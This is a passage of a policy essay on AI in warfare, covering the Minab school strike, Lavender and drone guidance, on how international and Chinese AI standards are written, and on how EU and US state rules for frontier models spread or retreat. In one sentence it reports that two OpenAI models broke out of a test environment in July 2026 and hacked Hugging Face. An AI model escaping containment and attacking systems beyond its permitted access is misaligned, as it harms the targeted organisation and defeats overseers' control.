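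Nobody has publicly established that AI selected the school. According to Air Force Times, former military officials told Semafor that "humans — not AI" were to blame because people had given Maven outdated data. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* found that a chatbot such as Claude had apparently not played a decisive role. But in October Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon's unpublished findings included an "overreliance on AI" as well as flawed intelligence and old imagery. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), a strongly partisan account, relays that report.

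Both descriptions could be true. One person can enter the wrong information, and the next can fail to check it because a program presents it convincingly. Researchers call this automation bias, and NBC Palm Springs reports that congressional Democrats have asked whether it contributed to the strike. To settle the question, the Pentagon would have to disclose what Maven displayed about the school, who saw the warnings and why they proceeded.

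The speed of war is a poor excuse in this case. The school was a fixed building, the strike came on the first day, and the senators point out that the administration had spent weeks planning. More automation might even have helped. Some targeting experts want software to compare proposed targets with public maps and alert a person to discrepancies. But the platform's existing warnings did not help, because officials could ignore them.

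The Pentagon's handling of the case has also weakened outside scrutiny. In 2021, it took less than a month to admit responsibility for a drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul. It was still withholding its findings on the Minab strike in October, more than seven months after the attack. As of early July, it had not asked the Defense Intelligence Agency for the final assessment that the agency almost always provides after a strike, according to CNN's report in Egypt Independent. A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that there were "reasonable grounds" to believe the Minab strike was a war crime, and the State Department dismissed the mission's report as not credible.

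### Gaza and Ukraine

The Israeli army has acknowledged using a system called the Gospel to recommend targets in Gaza, and says intelligence officers check its suggestions. The most serious allegations concern another system, Lavender. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported in *+972 Magazine* that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. According to the officers, staff often spent about 20 seconds on a person before approving an attack, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases. If that rate applied to the whole list, up to 3,700 people were listed by mistake.

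The army denied that it uses AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. The testimony of six insiders is substantial evidence, especially since they described their own work. But their account of how the army used the system remains an allegation because outsiders cannot examine Lavender's records.

In Ukraine, the best-established use of AI is guiding drones in the last part of their flight. An operator chooses a target on a video screen, and software steers the drone to it if jamming breaks the connection. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that autonomous guidance could raise the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. The operator cannot call off the attack once the connection is lost.

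Russia may have gone further. Ukraine's military intelligence agency said in June 2025 that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets on its own. The agency can examine captured drones, but it has an interest in making Russian weapons sound alarming. Even if its description is right, it does not show how often Russian units let the drone choose its own targets, or how many civilians the drone has hit by mistake.

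### Would authoritarian forces field unsafe weapons first?

There are good reasons to suspect that less constrained militaries neglect safeguards. A government that controls the press can hide a failed test or a massacre, and victims' families have no independent court to turn to. A military that is behind may accept a less reliable weapon because waiting seems worse. The Uran-9, a Russian uncrewed combat vehicle, fits this pattern.

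Democracies have also fielded unsafe automation. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries, which automate much of the work of identifying and engaging aircraft, shot down a British jet and a US Navy jet over Iraq, killing three allied airmen. Later, Israel and the United States were the first countries known to use AI to suggest thousands of targets. These cases show that authoritarian forces are not always the first to field such systems. They don't prove that Israel and the United States are more careless than China or Russia, because both countries were at war and had the technology, and their journalists and officials exposed the failures.

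Commanders everywhere also have selfish reasons to want reliable weapons. A drone that attacks its own side or fails under jamming loses battles, and a general who depends on central control does not want a drone to start a fight without orders. This explains why Chinese specialists write so much about trust even though voters and human rights groups do not pressure them to.

Their self-interest protects civilians much less. The missile that hit the Minab school appears to have flown to the coordinates it was given. The failure was in identifying what was there, and a commander can win a campaign despite many such mistakes. Armed forces are therefore more likely to invest in preventing malfunctions and friendly fire than in keeping lists of schools up to date, unless law, courts or public opinion make them do both.

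Open societies should have an advantage here. Reporters, senators and former officials have already explained much of what went wrong at Minab, and similar information about a Chinese or Russian strike would be much harder to get. But publicity improves safety only if it changes what the military does. A government that withholds its investigation and shrinks the office responsible for civilian protection gives up part of that advantage.

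### Loosening rules out of fear of a rival

Fear of rivals clearly influenced the Pentagon's 2026 strategy. According to Machi's *Pentagon Reveals New AI 'Acceleration' Strategy*, the department presented AI as central to staying ahead of peer adversaries. This shows a fear of what rivals can do, but not necessarily of how little they test, since a country might respond the same way to a capable competitor that tests carefully.

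Rivalry is a weaker explanation for the cuts to civilian protection. A former Pentagon official told AP that the Minab bombing was a natural result of those cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality. A more careful China probably would not have prevented the cuts, and outdated lists of schools seem unlikely to help the United States compete with it. Officials can cite a rival's lax standards to justify removing rules they already disliked.

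The United States also loosened its safeguards while many observers thought it was ahead. *An AI Military Gap Opens Between the U.S. and Everyone Else* describes allies and potential adversaries as stunned by how quickly the Pentagon had adopted AI. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that is far ahead can be more cautious. Military planners may doubt that their lead is that large, or expect it to disappear, but then the case for weaker safeguards depends on an estimate of Chinese progress that outsiders cannot check.

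Rivals are also watching the American changes. In June, Bloomberg reported that updated US targeting doctrine foresaw a more important role for AI. The Russian outlet Life.ru, which receives money from a government ministry, covered the story in *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), or "The Pentagon will entrust AI with choosing targets for strikes in future wars". The headline leaves out the human commander. A Russian officer who wants fewer restrictions can now point to the United States, just as American officials point to their rivals.

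## How standards bodies write AI standards, and who influences them

Countries that compete over AI also write standards for it together. In 2017, delegates meeting in Vladivostok, Russia, set up SC 42, the main international committee on AI standards, and appointed an American to chair it. The committee belongs jointly to ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Each member country has one vote, regardless of how strict its own laws are, so a competitor with weaker laws can help write the standard that others hope it will follow.

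### From proposal to certificate

The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, explains how an organisation should set up an AI management system, which is the set of policies and procedures it uses to control its work with AI. SC 42 formed an advisory group on the idea in October 2019 and approved a study justifying the project in April 2020, according to its parent body (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* dates the start of formal work to August 2020, the draft to November 2022 and publication to December 2023. The draft appeared in the same month as ChatGPT, so its drafters had done most of their work before the public had used a general-purpose chatbot.

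An ISO/IEC standard goes through five stages before publication. ISO/IEC (2026) give these rules in the current edition of their directives, where "participating members" are countries that have undertaken to work actively in the committee:

| Stage | What happens | What it takes to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A national standards body or another eligible group describes the project and nominates a leader | Two-thirds of participating members voting approve, and in a large committee at least five of them supply experts |
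| Drafting | Experts write a working draft | Consensus in the working group |
| Committee | Countries comment for 8 to 16 weeks | The chair judges that there is consensus |
| Enquiry | National bodies vote for 12 weeks | Two-thirds of participating members' votes are in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes are against |
| Approval | National bodies vote on the final text for six weeks | The same majorities, with no further technical changes |

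SC 42 had 45 participating members in 2025. If all of them and no other countries voted, 12 votes against would block a draft, so neither the United States nor China could block it alone. Abstentions do not count, so if 15 of the 45 abstained, eight votes against would be enough. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (2025), and interviewees told them that members from the Global South often abstained because they lacked the people to follow the work.

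The chair has considerable power before the votes. Consensus means that no important group maintains its opposition on a substantial issue, and the committee's leaders decide which groups are important. They have to hear objections and try to resolve them, but a country can't block a decision by continuing to object. In October 2024, for example, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) appointed a Korean editor for a report on machine-learning data despite an objection from France.

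Once ISO and IEC publish a management standard, an organisation can pay an outside auditor to check its procedures against the standard and issue a certificate. Roberts and Ziosi found that Anthropic and a few other companies had begun to use ISO/IEC 42001, though few organisations adopted international AI standards.

A frontier developer can earn that certificate without running any particular test for dangerous capabilities. The standard has to suit organisations of every size that provide or use AI, so it sets no capability threshold and no level of risk at which a developer must stop. The certificate shows that a company has procedures and follows them. Some interviewees preferred to certify organisations because a certificate for a single model could lose its value when the model is next updated. That is sensible, but it means the certificate shows little about the company's newest model.

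Many product standards, such as those that set dimensions and performance requirements for shipping containers, are detailed enough to test against. Roberts and Ziosi argue that advanced AI needs technical specifications in addition to standards, such as the benchmarks of MLCommons, an industry consortium, because ISO's standards take 18 to 36 months to develop and test methods change faster than that. They want ISO to handle well-understood problems and leave the newest ones to quicker bodies.

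### Six bodies, six kinds of authority

Several other organisations write AI standards, and the same safety requirement can have very different force depending on which of them adopts it.

| Body | Who takes part | Who decides | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC 42 (ISO and IEC) | 45 participating and 25 observing countries | National bodies, one vote each | Voluntary; countries may adopt the text |
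| International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency | Governments, with companies and universities | Members, usually by consensus | Voluntary unless a national law adopts the text |
| IEEE, a professional association | Engineers and companies | A ballot of registered participants, with 75% approval | Voluntary |
| JTC 21, the European committee | European national bodies and their experts | National bodies | Helps to prove compliance once the EU cites the text |
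| NIST, the US standards institute | Agency staff, with public comment | The agency | Voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it |
| TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee | Chinese agencies, companies and research institutes | The committee drafts and state agencies issue | Some texts mandatory, others recommended |

The ITU's AI work mostly concerns telecommunications networks. IEEE has published a standard on bias and is preparing criteria for evaluating language models. NIST has tried writing "zero drafts", preliminary texts that it develops with a wide range of contributors and then offers to formal standards bodies. Because the work of standards bodies overlaps, a company or government can take its proposal to whichever body is most likely to accept it, a practice that Roberts and Ziosi call "forum shopping".

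China's counterpart to SC 42 is a committee run by the China Electronics Standardization Institute and separate from TC260, according to the *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) by SESEC, a European standards office in China. A compromise that Chinese delegates accept in SC 42 therefore still has to reach TC260, which writes China's AI safety standards.

### How a voluntary text gains legal force

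The EU has the most developed method of giving technical standards legal weight. In February 2026, the European Commission described the process to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission first asks CEN and CENELEC, two private standards organisations, for a standard, which their joint committee, JTC 21, writes. The Commission then reviews the text and, if satisfied, cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. From that day, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. A company may comply in another way, but it must then show that it meets the requirement.

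In May 2023 the Commission asked for AI standards to be ready by 2025. One of them had to cover the quality management system that Article 17 of the EU AI Act requires of providers of high-risk AI, such as systems for hiring or policing. ISO/IEC 42001 looked like an obvious candidate. An expert on both committees told the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, for its report *Bias baked in* (2025), that American interests and large technology companies pushed hard for it. The Commission ruled it out. ISO's text deals with risks to the organisation, while the Act is concerned with risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The dispute delayed work on the quality management standard by more than a year.

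The delay also had less contentious causes. Smith's *What happened* points to the complexity of the texts, the standards bodies' limited resources and the size of the committee, which was among the largest in European standardisation. To speed up the work, CEN and CENELEC agreed in October 2025 to skip the final vote on a standard if the earlier enquiry vote was positive, and to save any comments for the next version. They called this exceptional and temporary in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

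EN 18286, the replacement for ISO/IEC 42001, became the first standard to support the Act. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and its citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The citation came 41 months after the Commission's first request. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presented it as one of the first in a larger set of standards that would also cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging.

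The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and postponed its duties for high-risk systems, and its recitals list late standards among the reasons. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected large companies of slowing the standards work on purpose. They offered no proof, but a company that wanted more time had a reason to prolong any argument.

These standards mostly do not cover frontier models. EN 18286 covers high-risk uses, while the EU addresses general-purpose models through a code of practice. European bodies also adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard in 2026, and iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2026) lists the Slovenian edition that followed in May. ISO/IEC 42001 can help a company organise its work, but the Commission accepted a different text for Article 17.

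If a committee fails to deliver a standard, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself. In the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, law professor Karen Yeung urged it to do so through a more open process. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to write common specifications but would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate.

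World Trade Organization (WTO) rules are one way international standards can gain legal force outside Europe. Under Article 2.4 of the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, governments should base technical regulations on any relevant international standards, unless a standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. Roberts and Ziosi consider this exception broad and describe the rule as encouragement. A government could justify departing from a standard with an argument like the Commission's for rejecting ISO/IEC 42001.

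The WTO rule does even less to influence a lax rival. It applies when a government regulates, so a country with no rule on testing frontier models has nothing to align with the international standard. The agreement also covers only trade in goods, while companies sell access to most frontier models as an online service. The rule is more likely to be a problem for a country whose requirements are stricter than the international standard.

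### Where influence enters

People can shape a standard well before anyone votes on it. The country or group that proposes a project nominates its leader and, under the directives, must make every effort to supply a first draft. Companies with internal policies can offer them as a basis for the text. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in this work for years, told Corporate Europe Observatory that "those who already have a policy can set the frame".

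A finished national or industry document has a similar advantage. ISO and IEC can publish an outside organisation's text as a "publicly available specification" after an eight-week ballot, which needs only a simple majority. A country that writes a good standard early can therefore propose it internationally while others are still discussing an outline. Texts published this way receive less scrutiny, and Roberts and Ziosi warn that such shortcuts make it easier for companies to capture the process.

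ISO and IEC try to limit national influence by requiring working group chairs, project leaders and editors to set aside their country's position. Experts also take part in a personal capacity, but their employers may still influence them. One participant in AI standardisation described people from seven countries who supported the same opinion and had the same line manager. A multinational can join the national body of every country where it has an office, while a small company usually joins one. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations to JTC 21, although they had to present each country's agreed position.

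The work also takes a lot of time. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees contrasted company experts who spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society representatives who struggle to find five. Another estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the procedures. The EU pays for some participation by groups that represent consumers, workers, the environment and small businesses. The European Trade Union Confederation received an average of €366,000 a year for all its standards work, of which AI is only a part. These groups can hold important posts, but they have no vote on the final text. The small-business association, for example, runs the working group responsible for EN 18286.

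Outsiders have trouble checking any of this. The European committees' code of conduct restricts participants from revealing who else attended. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who found no maladministration by the Commission in November 2026 but suggested ways to make the process more open (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026).

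### Counting Chinese and American influence

The Commission left a third European organisation, ETSI, out of its request for AI standards, reportedly because it thought American and Chinese companies had become dominant there.

In SC 42, the official list of posts gives little support to the idea that China dominates. The list from November 2024 has 17 current posts and 17 earlier ones, including some in temporary study groups:

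| Country | Current posts | Earlier posts |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3 | 1 |
| Japan | 3 | 3 |
| Ireland | 2 | 4 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 0 |
| China | 1 | 5 |
| Germany | 0 | 3 |
| Others | 6 | 1 |

China was more prominent in the committee's early years, when three people held its five posts. The posts Americans now hold include the two most senior, chair and committee manager. In October 2020, SC 42 reappointed the editors of 11 projects. Four had editors from Britain, one had an editor from China and none had an editor from the United States. The Chinese editor's project was a technical report, which cannot contain requirements or recommendations.

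Counting by employer gives a different result. The official list puts the chair under the United States, but Corporate Europe Observatory identified the chair in January 2025 as a vice president of Huawei's research arm. People could therefore cite the same post as evidence of American control or of Chinese control. Records of who wrote which clauses would be better evidence, but Roberts and Ziosi found that many standards bodies publish very little about who proposes and drafts their texts.

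The evidence on American companies is strongest for JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 143 people who appeared to be involved in the committee. Companies employed 54 of them and consultancies another 24, together 55%. Nearly a quarter of the company representatives, about 13 people or 9% of everyone identified, worked for American firms, including four each from Microsoft and IBM. More than half of the company representatives were European. All four people from Chinese companies worked for Huawei.

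By contrast, the Commission reports that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee in an internal survey begun in March 2025. Neither count covers all of JTC 21's more than 200 experts, and consultants have a commercial reason to advertise their role on LinkedIn. Headcounts may not be very informative anyway. Someone active in one national committee said about 20 people follow the work and at most five write the text.

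American companies had their clearest influence through earlier international documents. More than a third of the standards under development in JTC 21 closely resembled ISO/IEC texts. Seven of those texts had a named editor, and Microsoft employees had edited two of them and an IBM employee one. A Microsoft employee had edited ISO/IEC 42001 and also became the editor for the subject in JTC 21, but the committee did not adopt that text for Article 17 because the law required something else.

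The companies most involved in formal standards work do not always have the most capable models. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that OpenAI, among others, was largely absent from it. AI developers do not need a shared technical format to sell their products, and they can write guidance faster in industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum. Established software companies may therefore end up writing the international rules for frontier developers that did not take part.

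### China's AI safety standards

China has much more control over the standards that apply within its borders. On 20 March 2026, TC260 announced a working group on AI safety, according to Trivium China's *China establishes dedicated working group for AI safety standards* (2026). By mid-May, more than 350 representatives of over 200 organisations had met in Shanghai to discuss 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and TC260's work covers both.

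One draft Chinese standard sorts uses of AI into five levels of risk. China Briefing's *China’s Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification* explains that a use is rated by its highest applicable risk level, even if its other risks are low. A proposal on AI agents would require two human checks, where necessary, before certain high-impact actions, such as those affecting critical infrastructure. It would also require an agent's summary of sensitive data to be protected as strictly as the original, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026). These provisions are more specific than anything a company needs for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

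TC260's AI standards may not all become binding. Tech Jacks Solutions' *TC260 National AI Standards* (2026) lists four main standards for generative AI that took effect in 2025, and only the one on labelling AI-generated content is mandatory. Companies help write these documents. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Alibaba and Huawei contributed to TC260's non-binding AI safety framework, which it thought could become a foundation for later policy.

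TC260 also borrows from abroad. SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* reports that a proposal on protecting users' personal information refers to EU law, NIST's AI risk framework and an ISO/IEC standard. Foreign standards can evidently influence a rival without negotiation, at least on privacy, where the two sides' aims overlap. However, foreigners cannot always read the resulting standards. China finalised a standard on the safety of training data in April 2025, but CSET's translators could not find a public copy of the full final text, according to *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*.

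### Does consensus lower the level?

Committees that need broad agreement tend to avoid firm requirements. The expert who sat on both SC 42 and JTC 21 said ISO/IEC texts often remained recommendations because of industry lobbying, since "requirements cost industry a lot of money". The texts' definition of risk would also have let companies weigh harm to people against opportunity and profit. The expert said nobody in SC 42 challenged that definition until JTC 21 had to apply it to a law. The lack of objection suggests that SC 42's membership was as much at fault as the voting rule.

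Differences in values also push committees towards vaguer texts. Under an American rule of thumb for hiring, a group whose selection rate is below 80% of the most favoured group's may be facing discrimination. If employers interview half of the men who apply, the threshold for women is 40%. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that a system following this rule would be illegal in Britain. An international committee can avoid the conflict by telling companies to measure and document bias, without setting a threshold itself. Both countries can accept that text, but a company can comply with it without reducing its bias.

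EN 18286 shows that a consensus committee can also write requirements. JTC 21 included many of the same companies as SC 42, but a recommendation would have been useless there because only requirements help a company benefit from the legal presumption. A committee is therefore more likely to write requirements when a legislature has already decided what the standard must achieve. For frontier safety tests, a more basic obstacle is that experts have not yet agreed on good methods, so a committee that waits for consensus will publish either late or in general terms.

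### Would a rival follow a standard it helped to write?

Taking part in writing a standard is a good sign of future compliance when the standard makes products work together. A railway that ignores the common gauge cannot run its trains on its neighbours' tracks, so it loses by breaking the rule. But a developer that ignores a safety standard may save money while other people bear the risk. Roberts and Ziosi conclude that companies usually need pressure from regulators or customers, or concern for their reputation, before they adopt safety standards.

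ISO and IEC members have the right to adopt an international standard at home, but no duty to do so, even if they voted for it. There is no public record of which companies follow which standards, so nobody can readily compare participants with non-participants.

Participation could still help a little. A rival's engineers learn what others consider good practice, and they can remove demands that their companies could not meet. But removing demands can defeat the purpose, because a careless developer that helps write a standard requiring only what it already does will comply fully and be no safer. A government that wants to influence such a rival should check what the rival had to change to meet the standard.

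When suppliers lack an incentive to follow a standard, large customers can sometimes create one by demanding certificates. This is harder in AI, because developers sell the same model to many industries and few buyers are important enough to dictate terms.

### Military AI

These committees mostly don't cover military AI. JTC 21 writes standards for the EU AI Act, which excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. SC 42 sends its drafts to dozens of countries, and armed forces are unlikely to describe a weapon's weaknesses to delegates from a possible enemy. A defence ministry also sets the requirements for its own weapons and inspects them itself, so it has less use for a public certificate.

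Corporate Europe Observatory found that several JTC 21 experts had worked for NATO, national armed forces, intelligence services or security contractors. The committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, could not recall any case of a military agenda. The vice-chair, Patrick Bezombes, who used to lecture on AI for the French army, thought armed forces would instead have to rely on civilian standards because, in his view, they lack the skills and resources to maintain complex AI standards themselves. That reliance is most plausible for logistics and office software.

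Armed forces have technical standards that apply to automated weapons. MIL-STD-882E, the main American standard on system safety, ranks software by how much control it has over dangerous functions, with autonomous software at the top. The more control the software has and the more harm it could do, the more rigorously developers must analyse and test it. NATO members agree common standards on matters such as the control and airworthiness of uncrewed aircraft, and each country decides whether to apply them. China has its own series of military standards, called GJB. NATO's standards cannot serve as common rules between rivals because China and Russia have no part in writing them.

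Such standards deal mainly with malfunctions and with getting equipment to work together, and much less with outdated target data such as the record of the Minab school.

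## How rules for entering a large market spread, and when they retreat

A government with a large market can make safety a condition of selling there, which gives companies an incentive that voluntary technical standards lack. Foreign companies have to meet the condition too, and some then find it cheaper to meet it everywhere. The EU AI Act appears to have had some of this effect on frontier developers. But the EU postponed other parts of the Act in 2026, and the US federal government has tried to override state AI laws, the nearest American equivalents.

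### From California's cars to Brussels

In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel called this spread of strict rules the "California effect". US law lets California set tighter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the country. Carmakers did not want to lose such a big market, so they built cleaner cars. Other states could then adopt California's limits because suitable cars already existed, and in 1990 Congress tightened the national limits. Companies that had already paid for cleaner engines had less reason to oppose strict rules elsewhere, since those rules would burden competitors that had not. German carmakers that met American limits, for example, supported tighter ones in Europe.

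The law professor Anu Bradford argues in *The Brussels Effect* (2020) that EU rules spread when the market is large, the regulator is capable, the rules are strict, companies cannot avoid the rules by moving, and making one version of a product is cheaper than making two.

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) applied these conditions to the first draft of the AI Act and distinguished two kinds of spread. In a "de facto" effect, companies change what they sell outside the EU even though no law there requires it. In a "de jure" effect, other governments adopt similar laws. They may do so because they admire the EU's law, or because the EU promotes it through trade terms and international bodies. A similar law also costs a country's companies less if they already comply with the EU's.

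A company that faces strict rules in a large market has to decide whether to stay there and whether to sell the compliant version elsewhere. Suppose it earns €200 million a year in the EU and €800 million elsewhere, and complying with an EU rule costs €40 million a year. It stays in the EU because leaving would cost more. If selling the compliant version elsewhere would reduce its earnings outside the EU by 2%, or €16 million, and maintaining a second version would cost €30 million, it sells the compliant version everywhere. If the reduction would be 5%, or €40 million, it keeps two versions. The EU rule spreads only in the first case, although it is equally strict in both.

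### Which AI duties can stop at a border

Frontier models meet Bradford's conditions unevenly:

| Condition | Frontier models in the EU |
|---|---|
| Large market | About 450 million people, most of them in rich countries |
| Capable regulator | Power to impose large fines, but few staff |
| Strict rules | A binding duty to test the most powerful models, with no US federal equivalent |
| No escape by moving | The duty follows the sale, but a company can launch late or stay away |
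| One version cheaper than two | True of training and testing, less so of labels and features |

The last condition determines which duties are likely to spread. A developer that tests a model for dangerous capabilities before selling it in Europe has also tested the model it sells in Brazil. If it retrains the model to fix a problem, selling the more dangerous version elsewhere would mean paying to maintain both. Siegmann and Anderljung call such a split "early forking" because the two versions diverge early in development.

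Other duties are easy to confine to Europe. Since August 2026, chatbots in the EU have had to tell users they are talking to a machine, and AI-generated images, video and audio have had to carry labels, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). A company can switch off these disclosures and labels for users elsewhere, but Siegmann and Anderljung saw a modest chance that it would leave them on, since removing a label might look dishonest.

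Companies can also delay a product or withhold it. StartupCafe's *Meta (Facebook) lansează Muse AI în Uniunea Europeană* (2026) reports that Meta's AI agent Muse reached the EU in December 2026, three months after its American launch. The reason for that gap is not public, but in 2024 Meta blamed unpredictable regulation when it kept AI models that handle both images and text out of the EU. While a product is unavailable in the EU, users there avoid its risks but lose its benefits, and the rule does nothing for people elsewhere.

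Conditions of sale also have less influence on what companies do before they sell a model. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A company that never intends to sell a model in Europe could cause such an accident without breaching any European condition of sale.

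### Who signed the Code of Practice

The Act states its duties for general-purpose models in broad terms, and a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet them. The Code's transparency and copyright chapters apply to all such models, while its safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced. One commitment requires a developer to name who oversees, manages and monitors systemic risk and who independently checks that work, and to give those people enough staff, money and computing power, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026).

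The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Euronews, 2025). No Chinese company is on the list.

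A company that refuses to sign must still comply with the Act and show that it does so by other means, without the legal certainty that signatories gain. However, signing does not bring the presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would, and the Commission has not yet requested such a standard for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

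A signature is also weak evidence of good practice. Mistral signed every chapter but had the lowest safety grade of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index. xAI signed the safety chapter and received a D- for risk assessment. The index closed in June 2026, before the EU could fine either company.

Since 2 August, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them, and fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. For a company that makes a fifth of its sales in Europe, the maximum fine equals 15% of its European sales. Basing fines on worldwide turnover makes leaving more tempting for companies with few European customers, and breaking the rules more expensive for those that stay.

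Stan reports that the unit with these powers had 36 staff when the powers took effect. On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for developers of the most powerful models. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* described the office's earlier supervision as "very cooperative". Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies, so this may be partly praise for an approach that suited the firm's clients.

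### What changed outside Europe

*OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI has described how its safety and security work fits the Code. This does not prove a Brussels effect, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had safety frameworks before the Code existed, and its drafters could draw on them. For these companies, the Act mostly makes it harder to abandon a practice they began voluntarily.

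DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, seems to have organised its new safety policy around the European Code, even though it did not sign it. The policy's four risk areas, from cyberattacks to loss of control, closely match those that the Code requires every developer of an advanced model to assess, and DeepSeek uses the EU's term, "systemic risk". The company may be preparing to show compliance without signing, or it may have found the European list convenient.

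The de jure effect is harder to establish. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, has a category of "high-impact" AI that resembles the EU's high-risk one, but two legislatures can reach similar solutions independently. Siegmann and Anderljung thought China more likely than the United States to copy the EU, because China had adopted EU-inspired laws before. They expected China to leave out protections against the state's own use of AI.

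### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the Commission proposed a package called the Digital Omnibus to reduce the cost of EU rules on data, privacy and AI. It expected savings of €5 billion by 2029, according to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*. The part on AI changed these dates:

| Duties | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and policing | August 2026 | December 2027 |
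| High-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| General-purpose models | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | Unchanged |

Parliament approved the changes on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). Parliament said the delay would prevent legal uncertainty. The same law also added a ban on AI tools that create fake nude images of real people.

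Some delay was necessary because the standards were late, but competitiveness also influenced the decision. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) notes that supporters spoke of "burden reduction" and "protecting Europe's competitiveness", in line with Mario Draghi's report on the European economy. Raposo thinks the Act regulates too much and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly postpone the duties.

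The role of American pressure is less clear. At a Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry". That August, Trump threatened tariffs on countries with digital taxes or rules he considered unfair to American companies. European leaders therefore had a reason to avoid a dispute, but there is no public evidence that a particular threat produced the Omnibus. The timetable suggests that American pressure was not decisive, because the EU left in place the duties for general-purpose models, which fall mostly on American companies. It postponed other duties that many European companies also disliked.

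*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, promised to keep seeking an international agreement on AI security despite American resistance. The Commission faced criticism within the EU for enforcing the AI Act slowly and with too few resources.

Even a temporary retreat weakens the Brussels effect. A company that prepared for August 2026 spent money earlier than a competitor that waited, and gained little from it. Both now have less reason to prepare early for the next deadline, and a foreign government thinking of copying the high-risk rules has a reason to wait.

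### American states and the federal government

American states are creating a California effect of their own. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. New York's governor signed that state's frontier AI law in December 2025 on condition of changes that brought it closer to California's.

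California's publication requirements spread easily because anyone, including a reader in Beijing or a competitor, can see what an American developer has promised. But a company can publish a weak framework and still obey much of the law. California can fine a company at most $1 million per violation, while the EU could fine a company with a turnover of $20 billion up to $600 million.

In submissions to the White House in March 2025, OpenAI warned that a "patchwork" of state laws could undermine America's lead, and Google asked for a federal law that would override state laws on frontier models. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, quotes both as examples of companies using rivalry with China to ask for lighter rules at home.

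Two months later, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the duties in those laws remain unless a court or Congress removes them, as the Senate draft of autumn 2026 would.

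A single federal law could be better for safety than several state ones. If it required testing before release, it would be stricter than California's law and would cover developers nationwide. The 2025 moratorium would have removed state rules without replacing them with anything comparable. Companies that object only to differing state laws should accept a strict federal one, so whether they support required testing is a fair check of their motives.

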